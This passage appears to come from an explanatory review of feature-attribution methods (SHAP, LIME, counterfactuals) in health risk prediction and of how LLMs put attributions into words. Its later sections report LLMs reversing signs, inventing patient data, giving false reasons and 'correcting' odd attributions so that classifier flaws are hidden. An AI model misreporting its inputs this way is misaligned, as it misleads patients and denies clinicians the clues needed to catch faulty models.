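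If a faulty version of the diabetes classifier doubled everyone's predicted risk, the average would become 24%, the user's score would become 54%, and the contributions would become +24, +14 and −8. The contributions would still add up to the difference between the average and the user's score, glucose would still be the largest factor, and the narrative would read almost the same. The user could not tell from it that their actual risk is half of what the app reports.

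The misreading that matters most in practice is "lower your BMI and your risk falls by 7 points", which is wrong even as a statement about the classifier. With glucose and exercise known, removing BMI from the calculation lowers the score by 11 points, from 27% to 16%. If glucose were also unknown, removing BMI would lower the score by 3 points. The software removes BMI by replacing it with a mixture of other people's values, whereas losing five kilos would give the user one particular lower BMI. The attribution doesn't include the score at that BMI.

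Lowering a feature that has a positive attribution could even raise the score. For example, a classifier that uses only BMI might give a risk of 8% for a BMI below 25, 20% for 25 to 30, and 16% for above 30, perhaps because the training data contained few people in the top group. If 60% of the population is in the lowest group and 20% in each of the others, the average score is 12%. A person with a BMI of 31 scores 16%, so BMI contributes +4 percentage points. If they lose weight and their BMI falls to 29, their score rises to 20%.

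Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a user can't always tell from an attribution whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the model's output. With SHAP, or any other method that is additive and treats features separately when they don't interact, the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. This is because many models share the same attribution for a person but respond in opposite ways to a small change. The paper cites an earlier study of clinical trials, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival. A value of zero does not imply that.

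The theorem applies to flexible classes of models, such as neural networks, but not to linear ones. It concerns what an attribution can guarantee in the worst case, so a positive value for BMI may often indicate the direction of its effect correctly. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions failed on average across models, including in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend changing the input and rerunning the model, many times if necessary.

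Rerunning the classifier still doesn't show how the user's body would respond. Chen and colleagues point out that the "interventions" in marginal SHAP change values in a computer, not the things those values measure. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) showed clinicians the sentence "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" as an example of an explanation. The sentence describes a calculation, but it is easy to mistake for a trial result.

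There is trial evidence on the diabetes user's question. In the Diabetes Prevention Programme, which followed 3,234 people with impaired glucose tolerance at 27 centres, a lifestyle intervention reduced progression to diabetes by 58%. A chatbot could cite that figure as a reason to lose weight and exercise, and the advice would be valid whatever the attribution for BMI was.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

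LIME, an alternative to SHAP that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. In symbols, LIME selects the formula $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures how far $g$ departs from the classifier $f$ near this person's data, with $\pi$ defining "near", and the second penalises complicated formulas.

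A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would lead to a different result. The three methods suit different questions:

| Method | Question | Possible answer for the diabetes user |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How did the score get from the average to mine? | Glucose +12, BMI +7, exercise −4 |
| LIME | How does the score vary among people very similar to me? | It rises with glucose and BMI, and more steeply with glucose |
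| Counterfactual | What would have to be different for another result? | With a fasting glucose of 5.5 instead of 6.4, the score would be below 20% |

LIME works well only where a straight line approximates the classifier well. The contributions it assigns to features need not add up to the classifier's score. Because it draws new randomly altered copies of the person's data each time, two runs can give different explanations for the same person. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than SHAP.

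Counterfactuals come closest to what users want to know, since the software has run the classifier on the altered data, but they can still be useless as advice. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, generated counterfactuals for patients with liver disease, keeping demographic features fixed and limiting how far the blood values could change. One goal was to find changes that would turn a prediction of cirrhosis into one of good health. Raising the level of cholinesterase, a protein made by the liver, might do this. But cholinesterase is low in cirrhosis because the liver has lost working cells, and raising the level would not restore them.

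### Disagreement between methods

The methods measure different things, so they often produce different lists. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem and reported that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. The size of the disagreement varies across recent health studies.

Alalawi compared SHAP and LIME for five classifiers and four groups of people, from blood donors to patients with cirrhosis. The two methods had between one and four of their top five features in common. The dataset had only 615 people, with 21 in the smallest group, so some of the disagreement may be noise. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* found that as cases became rarer in the British lung cancer records used for training, LIME's top ten features differed more from those of a model trained on equal numbers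 of cases and non-cases. The classifier was retrained at each step, so its own behaviour may also have changed.

In other studies the methods agreed well. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found the same top three features with both methods: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which used electrical signals from eye movements, the two rankings correlated at 0.72 to 0.83 for classifiers that combine many trees, but only 0.24 for a single tree.

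Two attribution methods can also largely agree on which features matter but rank them differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, yet LIME's first feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. A narrative that opens with "the biggest factor was" depends on this order. The study used loan data, but the calculation isn't specific to loans.

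*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) reports the largest gap between feature rankings in a diabetes study. High blood pressure ranked first of 12 features by SHAP and last by permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when software shuffles one feature's values among people. The researchers explain that SHAP captured how high blood pressure combines with high cholesterol and hypertension. Hypertension is another name for high blood pressure, so the classifier could presumably recover much of the shuffled information from the duplicate feature. Both rankings can be right, but "blood pressure was the most important factor" and "blood pressure made no difference" would leave readers with opposite impressions. The paper has weaker evidence that the methods disagree in general, because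 none of the correlations it reports between the full rankings is statistically significant.

Explanations can also differ because the classifiers differ. Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, trained classifiers to detect a thickened heart muscle from one set of heart tracings, which three programs had measured in different ways. The three best classifiers were almost equally accurate. SHAP's top feature was the duration of one wave for the first, its height for the second, and its height at another electrode for the third. Zhou and colleagues call these patterns distinct but clinically coherent, so a cardiologist could probably accept any of them.

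### The case against explaining opaque models

Some researchers conclude that medicine should not rely on post-hoc explanations at all. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) distinguishes two alternatives. Developers can build models that people can read directly, or treat the model as a black box and test whether it is reliable.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of readable models. A points-based questionnaire such as the Finnish score needs no SHAP values, since anyone can see how many points each answer adds. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, agree that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They developed SHAP for cases where a complex model predicts better.

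In Alalawi's repeated tests, the best complex classifier scored 0.684 on a measure that counts each disease stage equally, against 0.598 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. But logistic regression came first on one split of the same data. Alalawi treats readable models as an ideal and considers SHAP and LIME the most practical way to explain complex ones. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about simple models in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, citing a readable stroke predictor that matched the most accurate algorithms. A developer would need to try both simple and complex models on the relevant data before accepting that an opaque classifier is necessary.

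In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods fail in ways that can mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously validating models on data from the place where they were developed and from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help people examine a model in general, but a user who sees one explanation for one patient often has only intuition to judge it by. Babic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021. In a passage quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they say post-hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better.

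Cinà and colleagues reply that choosing between validation and explanation is a "false dichotomy". Validation measures a model's performance across many patients, while an explanation gives a clinician something to check in one case. They accept that image explanations are hard to judge, because a highlighted patch doesn't show which feature of it the model used. But glucose and BMI have clear meanings, so a clinician who sees them listed can consider whether the output makes sense. They also report that developers use explanations to discard the vast majority of models as clinically implausible before the test phase.

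Developers use feature attributions to look for data leakage, where the training data contain information that gives away the answer. If the top feature of a diabetes predictor were a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug, any doctor would see that the classifier was identifying patients who already had the diagnosis. A standard test might miss this because the test records would contain the same prescriptions, and so might a test on data from another hospital. Health Exec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses* reports on an imaging study in which models relied on misleading shortcuts in internal and external data. The researchers warn that external testing alone may not be enough to detect badly behaved models.

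Attributions do not reliably detect leakage, though. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies here too, so a value near zero does not prove that a classifier ignores a suspicious feature. Some leakage also involves no suspicious feature. Kishore and Navaneethan describe studies that created artificial patients from the full dataset before separating the test records, so information about the test patients entered the training data. This can noticeably inflate measured performance, but the SHAP values would look normal.

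Both sides have a point, but the replies mostly defend explanations as a tool for developers and trained clinicians. Cinà and colleagues propose training as the remedy for misunderstanding, but the user of a diabetes app has no such training, cannot inspect the data, and sees one explanation of one score. Developers could use SHAP to find faults in a classifier without showing the values to patients, so its usefulness for debugging is not a reason to include SHAP values in a chatbot's reply.

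### What else a reader needs to know

To judge a score of 27%, a reader first needs evidence of the classifier's calibration. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which measures only how well the classifier ranks people. It is the chance that a random person with the disease gets a higher score than a random person without it. Kishore and Navaneethan point out that a classifier with a good AUC of 0.85 could still assign a 70% risk to a group in which 30% have the disease. Stating how many people with similar scores developed diabetes, and over what period, would be more useful.

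The figures should also come from people like the reader. According to Kishore and Navaneethan, 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained their models on the same 768 records of Pima women in Arizona, collected in the late 1980s. They also cite a classifier whose AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 in a subgroup with different demographics. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for cancer models used at new institutions or with new patient populations. A feature attribution doesn't show whether the classifier performs poorly for the reader's group.

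Attributions can also mislead when some inputs were never measured. Kishore and Navaneethan merged a clinical dataset with a telephone survey that had no blood tests, and filled in the missing glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) with the median in about 72% of the training records. The merged classifier had an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.978 for one trained only on records with real blood tests. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the two were tested on different people and these blood tests are the ones that define diabetes. The researchers also argue that the filled-in values made glucose and HbA1c look less important in the SHAP results. A chatbot could then tell someone that glucose had little effect on their score even though nobody had tested their glucose.

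A single percentage doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes* (Barrancotto, Di Cola and colleagues, 2026), a review of risk prediction for a liver procedure, recommends estimating both the probability of an outcome over a defined period and the uncertainty of that estimate. SHAP values usually come without a margin of error, so "+7 for BMI" looks equally certain whether the classifier was trained on 600 people or 600,000. If the diabetes app advises a blood test for anyone whose risk is above 20%, the advice holds across a plausible range of 22–33%, but with a range of 12–45% the user's risk could be on either side of the threshold.

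## Errors introduced when a language model puts the attribution into words

An LLM can misreport an attribution even when every number in its prompt is right. For the invented diabetes user, SHAP gives +11 points for glucose, +7 for BMI and −3 for exercise. An LLM might report the −3 as "exercising only three times a week added to your risk". This sounds reasonable but gets the sign wrong, so the user would believe that the app had counted their exercise against them. Researchers can measure such errors fairly well because the prompt contains the correct values.

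### Scoring a narrative against the attribution

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduced a method for finding errors in the narratives, and later studies adapted it. A second LLM, the extractor, reads the finished narrative without access to the SHAP values. For each feature mentioned, it records the stated value, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and the importance rank. Ordinary code then compares these records with the SHAP table.

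Suppose the diabetes narrative reads: "Your fasting glucose of 6.4 mmol/L raised your risk the most. Exercising only three times a week also raised it, and so, to a lesser extent, did your high BMI." The comparison would look like this:

| Feature | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 6.4, correct | Raised, correct | 1st, correct |
| Exercise | 3 sessions, correct | Raised, wrong | 2nd, wrong |
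| BMI | No number given | Raised, correct | 3rd, wrong |

The same formula gives an accuracy for each column:

$$XA = \frac{\sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)}{n - m}$$

- $XA$ stands for value accuracy, sign accuracy or rank accuracy.
- $x_j$ is what the extractor found for feature $j$, and $x_j^*$ is the correct entry.
- $\delta$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.
- $n$ is the number of features, and $m$ is the number for which the extractor found nothing (written $\varnothing$).

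The example has a value accuracy of 2/2, or 100%, because the formula leaves out the missing BMI figure. Its sign accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, and its rank accuracy is 1/3, or 33%. The LLM made one sign mistake and one ranking mistake, but the ranking mistake lowers the score more because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place.

He and Martens (2026) instead count missing entries as correct in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. If a narrative states one value correctly, gets another wrong and omits a third, the first formula gives 50% and theirs gives 67%, so their value accuracies are not directly comparable with those from other studies.

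The extractor can also make mistakes. To test how often it misses errors, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features before GPT-4o wrote 60 narratives, so that the text would disagree with the true table. The extractor, also GPT-4o, flagged all 60. This was a fairly easy test, since shuffling tends to create several errors and the extractor had to detect only one. The researchers then wrote 60 narratives themselves. The extractor flagged eight, but seven of those were wrong or ambiguous, which left one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. The test also showed that people make these mistakes, since the hand-written narratives had a sign accuracy of about 97%.

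### How often the direction is wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues used this scoring to compare five LLMs. They trained a random forest on each of four public datasets, none of them clinical: German loan applications from the 1970s, a survey of Saudi employees, Portuguese school records and American law-school records. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and linked that prediction to a decision, such as refusing a loan or assigning remedial classes.

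Each LLM explained all 400 decisions. The prompt contained the person's data, typical values among accepted people, the predicted probability, the decision threshold, the three features with the largest SHAP values, and an explanation of what positive and negative SHAP values mean. The LLM had to state the direction of each feature's effect. A sixth LLM, from a company that had made none of the other five, did the extraction. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found that 94 were fully correct and only one of the six mistakes concerned a sign.

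The first three columns of figures below are averages over the four datasets. The last is a calculation from the sign accuracies.

| LLM | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Narratives with all three signs right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 84% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 72% |
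| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 36% |

Readers see a whole narrative, so the last column is closer to their experience than the sign accuracy is. If errors are independent, Ministral's sign accuracy of 76.2% means that all three signs are right in about 44% of its narratives (0.762³), and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 98.6% means about 96%. Real errors probably aren't independent. Ministral's share could be as high as 76% if its errors cluster in the same narratives, or as low as about 29% if they are spread out as much as possible. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the range is only 96–99%, so assuming independence makes little difference.

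The LLMs were much better at copying numbers than at reporting whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. All of them stated at least 90% of feature values correctly on every dataset, and four of the five never misstated the predicted probability. So a user who checks that a diabetes chatbot has their glucose and BMI right learns little about whether it correctly reports which features raised or lowered their predicted risk.

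In 86% of the sign errors, the LLM presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest LLMs did this with 51–59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For an LLM with an average sign accuracy of 71% or 76%, accuracy on favourable features is therefore much lower. The health equivalent of a favourable feature is one that lowers the risk, such as regular exercise.

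Older LLMs scored higher in the 2024 study, where four of them reached sign accuracies of 96% or more. That study used larger models than GPT-4o mini and a mix of favourable and unfavourable predictions, which probably made the task easier. Van den Bulck and colleagues expect faithfulness to keep improving as models do. But they also point out that institutions may choose a small model they can run on their own computers to protect personal data, and they tested one such model, Ministral 14B. Hospitals have an obvious reason to make that choice.

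There is less direct evidence from health data. The 100 narratives that He and Martens set out to repair included 20 about diabetes and 20 about stroke, each covering four features. Five of the diabetes narratives and seven of the stroke narratives contained at least one error in a value, sign or rank. Sign accuracy was 98.8% for diabetes and 93.8% for stroke, so many of the errors were in the order of importance. These figures come from the worst of four runs by one LLM; the researchers chose that run to leave room for improvement.

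### Why LLMs give false reasons

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty narratives and found two mechanisms. In one, the narrative follows the LLM's prior expectation instead of the attribution. Among the Saudi employees, having 1–5 years of experience always made the prediction more favourable. GPT-4o mini's narratives gave the opposite effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". In the German data, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history could each count in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time.

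In the other mechanism, the LLM invents a reason because nothing in the prompt seems to justify the decision. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three listed features made passing more likely, yet the classifier had marked them for remedial classes. Two of the LLMs presented favourable features as risks, writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

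This situation can arise whenever a decision threshold lies below the average score. Suppose the diabetes app flagged everyone above 8% to miss as few cases as possible. A user who scored 10% would be below the 12% average, and glucose, BMI and exercise might all have lowered their score. In that case, an accurate explanation would be that the app flagged them because its threshold is low. An LLM that has to explain "why you are at risk" may instead wrongly blame their BMI. Screening tools often use low thresholds, so developers should state the threshold and test such cases.

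The LLM sometimes changes the facts as well. GPT-4o mini replaced some employees' data with the most common value among accepted employees, then based its explanations on the false values. It told people who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers".

### Which people get the worse explanation

An LLM can serve some groups worse than others even if it makes the same mistake about everyone. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had 1–5 years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, so GPT-4o mini's mistake about experience affected women more often. The model gave the correct sign for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. It did so for 34% of younger employees and 67% of older ones.

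To find the cause of the errors, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each narrative with the person's protected attributes (such as sex, age and race) in the prompt, without them, and with one of them changed. The classifiers never used these attributes. When the prompt described young employees as older, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the most important feature fell only from 34% to 32%. The errors came from the employees' other data, so hiding their age or sex could not prevent them. GPT-4o mini also invented values more often without the protected attributes, in 20 of 38 cases compared with 6 when they were included.

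The researchers found 19 statistically significant group differences in faithfulness, all in the three cheaper LLMs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed none, mainly because they handled the difficult feature values correctly.

Other differences did come from the protected attributes, even with the best LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It told 38% of non-white law-school applicants that race and gender had played no role in the decision, but only 12% of white applicants. When the prompt relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The disclaimer is true, but it takes up space in a narrative limited to 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28.0% when it did not. In the school data, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls, and the gap closed when the prompt left out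 their sex.

Withholding protected attributes removed most of these differences in content and tone. The differences between groups stopped being significant only when the researchers both withheld the attributes and used one of the two most expensive LLMs. They sampled 100 people per dataset, so they could have missed smaller differences.

Health tools can rarely use this combination, because age and sex are often inputs to the classifier and belong in an honest explanation. In this study, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students whose records described their health as poor, and in 2% of those for healthier students. In nearly half of these mentions it treated health as a cause, telling one student that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus", although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used health. A diabetes chatbot could make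 the same mistake if its prompt includes a diagnosis that the classifier did not use. Developers can reduce that risk by leaving such data out of the prompt.

### When the classifier itself is wrong

Sign errors do the most damage when a classifier has learned something dangerous, because an unexpected sign may be the only visible clue. In the best-known example, from the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home.

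*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below the average. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

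The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they could not tell what similar patterns it might have learned. In the logistic regression, anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before removing or editing those parts of the model.

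Suppose a hospital today used an opaque classifier with the same flaw and explained its scores with SHAP and an LLM. A patient with asthma gets a risk score of 5%, against an average of 11%, and SHAP attributes −4 points to asthma. If the LLM's explanation lists asthma among the factors that lowered the risk, a doctor will probably ask why. If the LLM "corrects" the sign, the doctor reads that asthma raised the risk but the patient's age and normal test results outweighed it. The score is still 5%, but the explanation now makes medical sense, so the doctor loses the one clue that the score is wrong and may send the patient home.

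There is experimental evidence that LLMs make such corrections. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the sign of every SHAP value in the prompt, along with the order of importance. At their usual error rate, the four LLMs tested would have restored the original sign about 4% of the time, but they restored it in roughly 15–31% of cases. In the school data, they did so most often for past course failures, where the reversed table implied that failing courses had helped the student. These were 2024 models, and a table with every sign reversed is an extreme case. But the same models scored 96% or higher on ordinary tables, so a good score on a sensible classifier is weak evidence of how an LLM will report a strange one.

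A narrative can also keep the correct sign and still make a dangerous pattern look like medical knowledge. Many prompts ask the LLM to suggest why each feature had its effect. For asthma, it might suggest that people with the condition are quick to notice breathing trouble and seek help, and the narrative's sign accuracy would still be 100%.

It is better for an explanation to point out a counterintuitive attribution than to hide it. In one diabetes narrative from the experiments by He and Martens, being 29 slightly raised a patient's predicted risk, although the patient was younger than average. An LLM reviewing the text proposed adding the word "paradoxically". A developer could also have code compare the sign of each attribution with the direction doctors expect and print a warning when the two disagree.

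### Checking and rewriting

Software that detects an error can also send the narrative back for correction, as in a loop that He and Martens built. An evaluator extracts the values, signs and ranks from the narrative, compares them with the SHAP table and reports, for example, that a feature has a sign error. Another LLM, whose prompt still contains the SHAP table, rewrites the narrative. The loop repeats until it reaches a limit or the evaluator finds no errors.

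The researchers started with 100 narratives about five datasets, including the diabetes and stroke data. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both jobs, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. The paper calls this three rounds because it counts the original text as the first. Unfaithful diabetes narratives fell from five to one, and unfaithful stroke narratives from seven to none.

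Weaker or cheaper LLMs needed more detailed feedback. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 14 narratives unfaithful when the evaluator reported only the type of error, but five when the feedback also gave the right answer, such as which direction to write. Most of the improvement came in the first two rewrites, and most of the LLMs gained little from continuing to ten rounds.

The researchers also tested adding another LLM to review the text for smooth, logical writing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding this reviewer raised the final number of unfaithful narratives from 9 to 28. Some of its suggestions grouped all the favourable factors together, so the factors were no longer listed in order of importance. Others reversed the direction of a feature's effect because the true direction seemed illogical. Developers who polish a chatbot's text after checking it should therefore check it again.

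The 90% figure also depends on the evaluator. Some of the narratives it still flagged were arguably correct but used words such as "slightly" and "minor" that left the order of importance unclear. When five LLMs voted on what each narrative meant, only one unfaithful narrative remained. Errors that the evaluator misses are a more serious concern. He and Martens did not look for these because checking every approved narrative by hand was impractical and the 2024 test had found none. But the same evaluator guides the rewriting and produces the final count, so any error it consistently misses would go uncorrected and uncounted.

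### Adding medical knowledge to the prompt

Developers can also try to prevent errors by giving the LLM more reliable material. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for intensive care patients with acute heart failure. Its classifier estimates the risk of dying in hospital, and ordinary code, rather than the LLM, turns the SHAP values into statements about which features raised or lowered that risk. The system then retrieves the patient's clinical notes, related entries from a standard medical vocabulary, and a hand-made guide to each feature's normal thresholds and expected effects. An LLM combines all of this into a narrative.

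The researchers generated the narrative 30 times from the same inputs. The features mentioned accounted for 94% of the total size of the main attributions, so the narratives left out little of importance. But on average, only 72% of the required items had the right name, value and direction. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which compared each narrative with a slightly different, resampled attribution.

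A second LLM rated the narratives 0.81 out of 1 overall, compared with 0.56 for a plain-text version of the SHAP values. Nearly all of the improvement was in plausibility, usefulness and ease of understanding. The two scored almost the same on faithfulness, at 0.76 and 0.75. A plain restatement of SHAP values should score close to 1 on faithfulness, so the LLM's ratings are probably a rough measure. No clinicians rated the text, though the researchers plan to ask them.

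The LLM also kept adding information that was not in its inputs, despite strict instructions. In some runs, a smaller model wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed otherwise. A larger model was more reliable.

One quality measure in *NEURON* rates clinical plausibility by comparing the narrative with the expected direction of each feature, giving full marks for agreement and none for contradiction. This would be risky for a classifier like the pneumonia model, because an accurate report that asthma lowered the predicted risk would score zero, while a false statement that asthma raised it would get full marks. A developer who chose prompts or LLMs by this score alone would favor those that make this error, which hides defects in the classifier.

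An explanation can also become better grounded in medicine without becoming more faithful to the classifier. In the intensive-care study by Zhu and colleagues, a four-step process that consulted clinical guidelines raised a score for guideline use from 0.14 to 0.76, but the average overlap between the narrative's factors and SHAP's top three features fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The comparison covered only 14 patients and one small LLM, whose prompt contained no SHAP values, so it doesn't show that the same would happen in a system like *NEURON*.

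### What a perfect score leaves out

The accuracy formula ignores features that the extractor cannot find in the narrative, so an LLM can score well by omitting features. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* contains an example from credit scoring. The narrative listed a borrower's age, income, loan purpose and housing status as reasons for a high risk. According to the attribution, only housing status among these had raised the risk, and the other three had lowered it. The narrative also omitted the loan's size, which had raised the risk. Its sign accuracy was 25%, but would have been 100% if the LLM had mentioned only housing status.

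Studies need to separately measure coverage, the share of the most important features that an explanation mentions. In the tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the LLMs mentioned 94–99.9% of the top three features. But the prompts gave no SHAP values for the other features, so anything an LLM wrote about those features' influence was a guess.

The scores also don't cover causal claims or advice that the LLM adds. One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives about a refused loan had perfect value, sign and rank accuracy. But it also said that a low account balance signals a limited financial cushion, and told the applicant that the most effective way to improve their chances was to ask for a much shorter loan. It also suggested borrowing less, although the prompt contained no SHAP value for the amount. As with the diabetes chatbot's advice about weight, nobody had checked these suggestions by running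 the classifier on the changed data.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and judge them by plausibility rather than faithfulness. They tried to detect bad ones automatically using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. This worked on isolated sentences, with "Exercise is unhealthy" having almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers made 47 assumptions less reasonable by hand, perplexity rose for all but five. But when LLMs wrote narratives about reversed SHAP values, the perplexity of their assumptions did not rise consistently, and for some models it fell. The LLMs had probably found plausible-sounding reasons for false claims. Perplexity therefore cannot replace a person with medical knowledge in checking added claims.

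Finally, all these scores measure agreement with the SHAP table, so they cannot detect errors in SHAP itself. If the table assigns importance to a feature that the classifier never used, a narrative that repeats the claim gets a perfect score, and a rewriting loop would not correct it.

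## Explanations written without access to the classifier's workings

Researchers can check an LLM's narrative against an attribution if there is one. There is no attribution in prediction-only systems, where the LLM is given only another model's prediction and has to justify it, or in systems where the LLM is itself the classifier.

### Reasons for a prediction already made

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, built a prediction-only system for an experiment on skin diagnosis. An image classifier labelled photographs as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or nevus, a mole. The researchers sent each photograph and its label to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The prompt presented the label as the diagnosis and asked GPT-4V to explain the reason for it to a lay person. GPT-4V received no other information about the classifier.

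This prompt fixes the conclusion in advance by asking why the mole is a melanoma, with no option to answer that it probably isn't. It also tells GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, irregular borders, multiple colours and large diameter, and to skip any item without visual evidence. That instruction discourages invented signs, but it also removes the evidence against the label. If a mole has one uneven edge and is otherwise reassuring, the explanation will mention only the uneven edge.

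In one case, the classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, a benign but irregular-looking mole, as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation matched the mole's irregular features to the melanoma criteria for symmetry, colour and border, and included the words "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That description may well be accurate, but it is not a sufficient reason to diagnose melanoma, and people without medical training are unlikely to notice the mistake.

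Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V's explanations rarely contained invented signs but often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, and some explanations of wrong predictions scored well on both. (Wrong predictions also misled lay participants more when this text came with them, as the next section describes.)

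Bayes' rule shows how little such an explanation should affect a reader's confidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Each lay participant saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, so the odds that a prediction was right were 5 to 1 before the participant read the explanation. Suppose the LLM writes a convincing explanation for 95% of right predictions and 90% of wrong ones. After the participant reads a convincing explanation, the odds become 5 × 0.95/0.90, or about 5.3 to 1, and the chance that the prediction is right rises from 83.3% to 84.1%. Developers can estimate how one-sided their own system's explanations are by giving the LLM the same cases with the labels swapped and asking clinicians how convincing they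 find the explanations.

The invented diabetes user's data could be used to explain either a high or a low risk score. Given a score of 27%, an LLM could write that a fasting glucose of 6.4 mmol/L and a BMI of 31 raise the risk. Given a score of 6%, it could write that three exercise sessions a week help keep the risk low and that the glucose is still below the diabetic range. All of these statements are reasonable, and the LLM needs no information about how the classifier works to write them.

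These explanations can still be useful as a list of clinical criteria to check. They may remind a doctor to look at a mole's border, or prompt the diabetes user to ask about their glucose. But they are not evidence of what the classifier used. The skin classifier might have responded to the lighting in the photograph, and GPT-4V would still have written the same explanation. In the intensive-care test by Zhu and colleagues, where the language model also had no access to the classifier's workings, the reasons in the narratives overlapped little with SHAP's top three features.

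### When the language model makes the prediction

In two health tools, an LLM explains its own predictions rather than another model's. It might seem better placed to do this, but the developers have done little to test the explanations.

In *Generative Large Language Model—Powered Conversational AI App for Personalized Risk Assessment*, Roshani, Zhou and colleagues describe a mobile app that estimates whether a child's COVID-19 is severe. Their data cover 393 children from the emergency departments of two American hospitals. Of these children, 109 became severely ill. The app asks questions about symptoms and background, and an LLM reduces each reply to yes or no. These answers go into a prompt that asks whether the patient shows severe symptoms. The risk score is a probability that the software calculates from the LLM's internal scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word.

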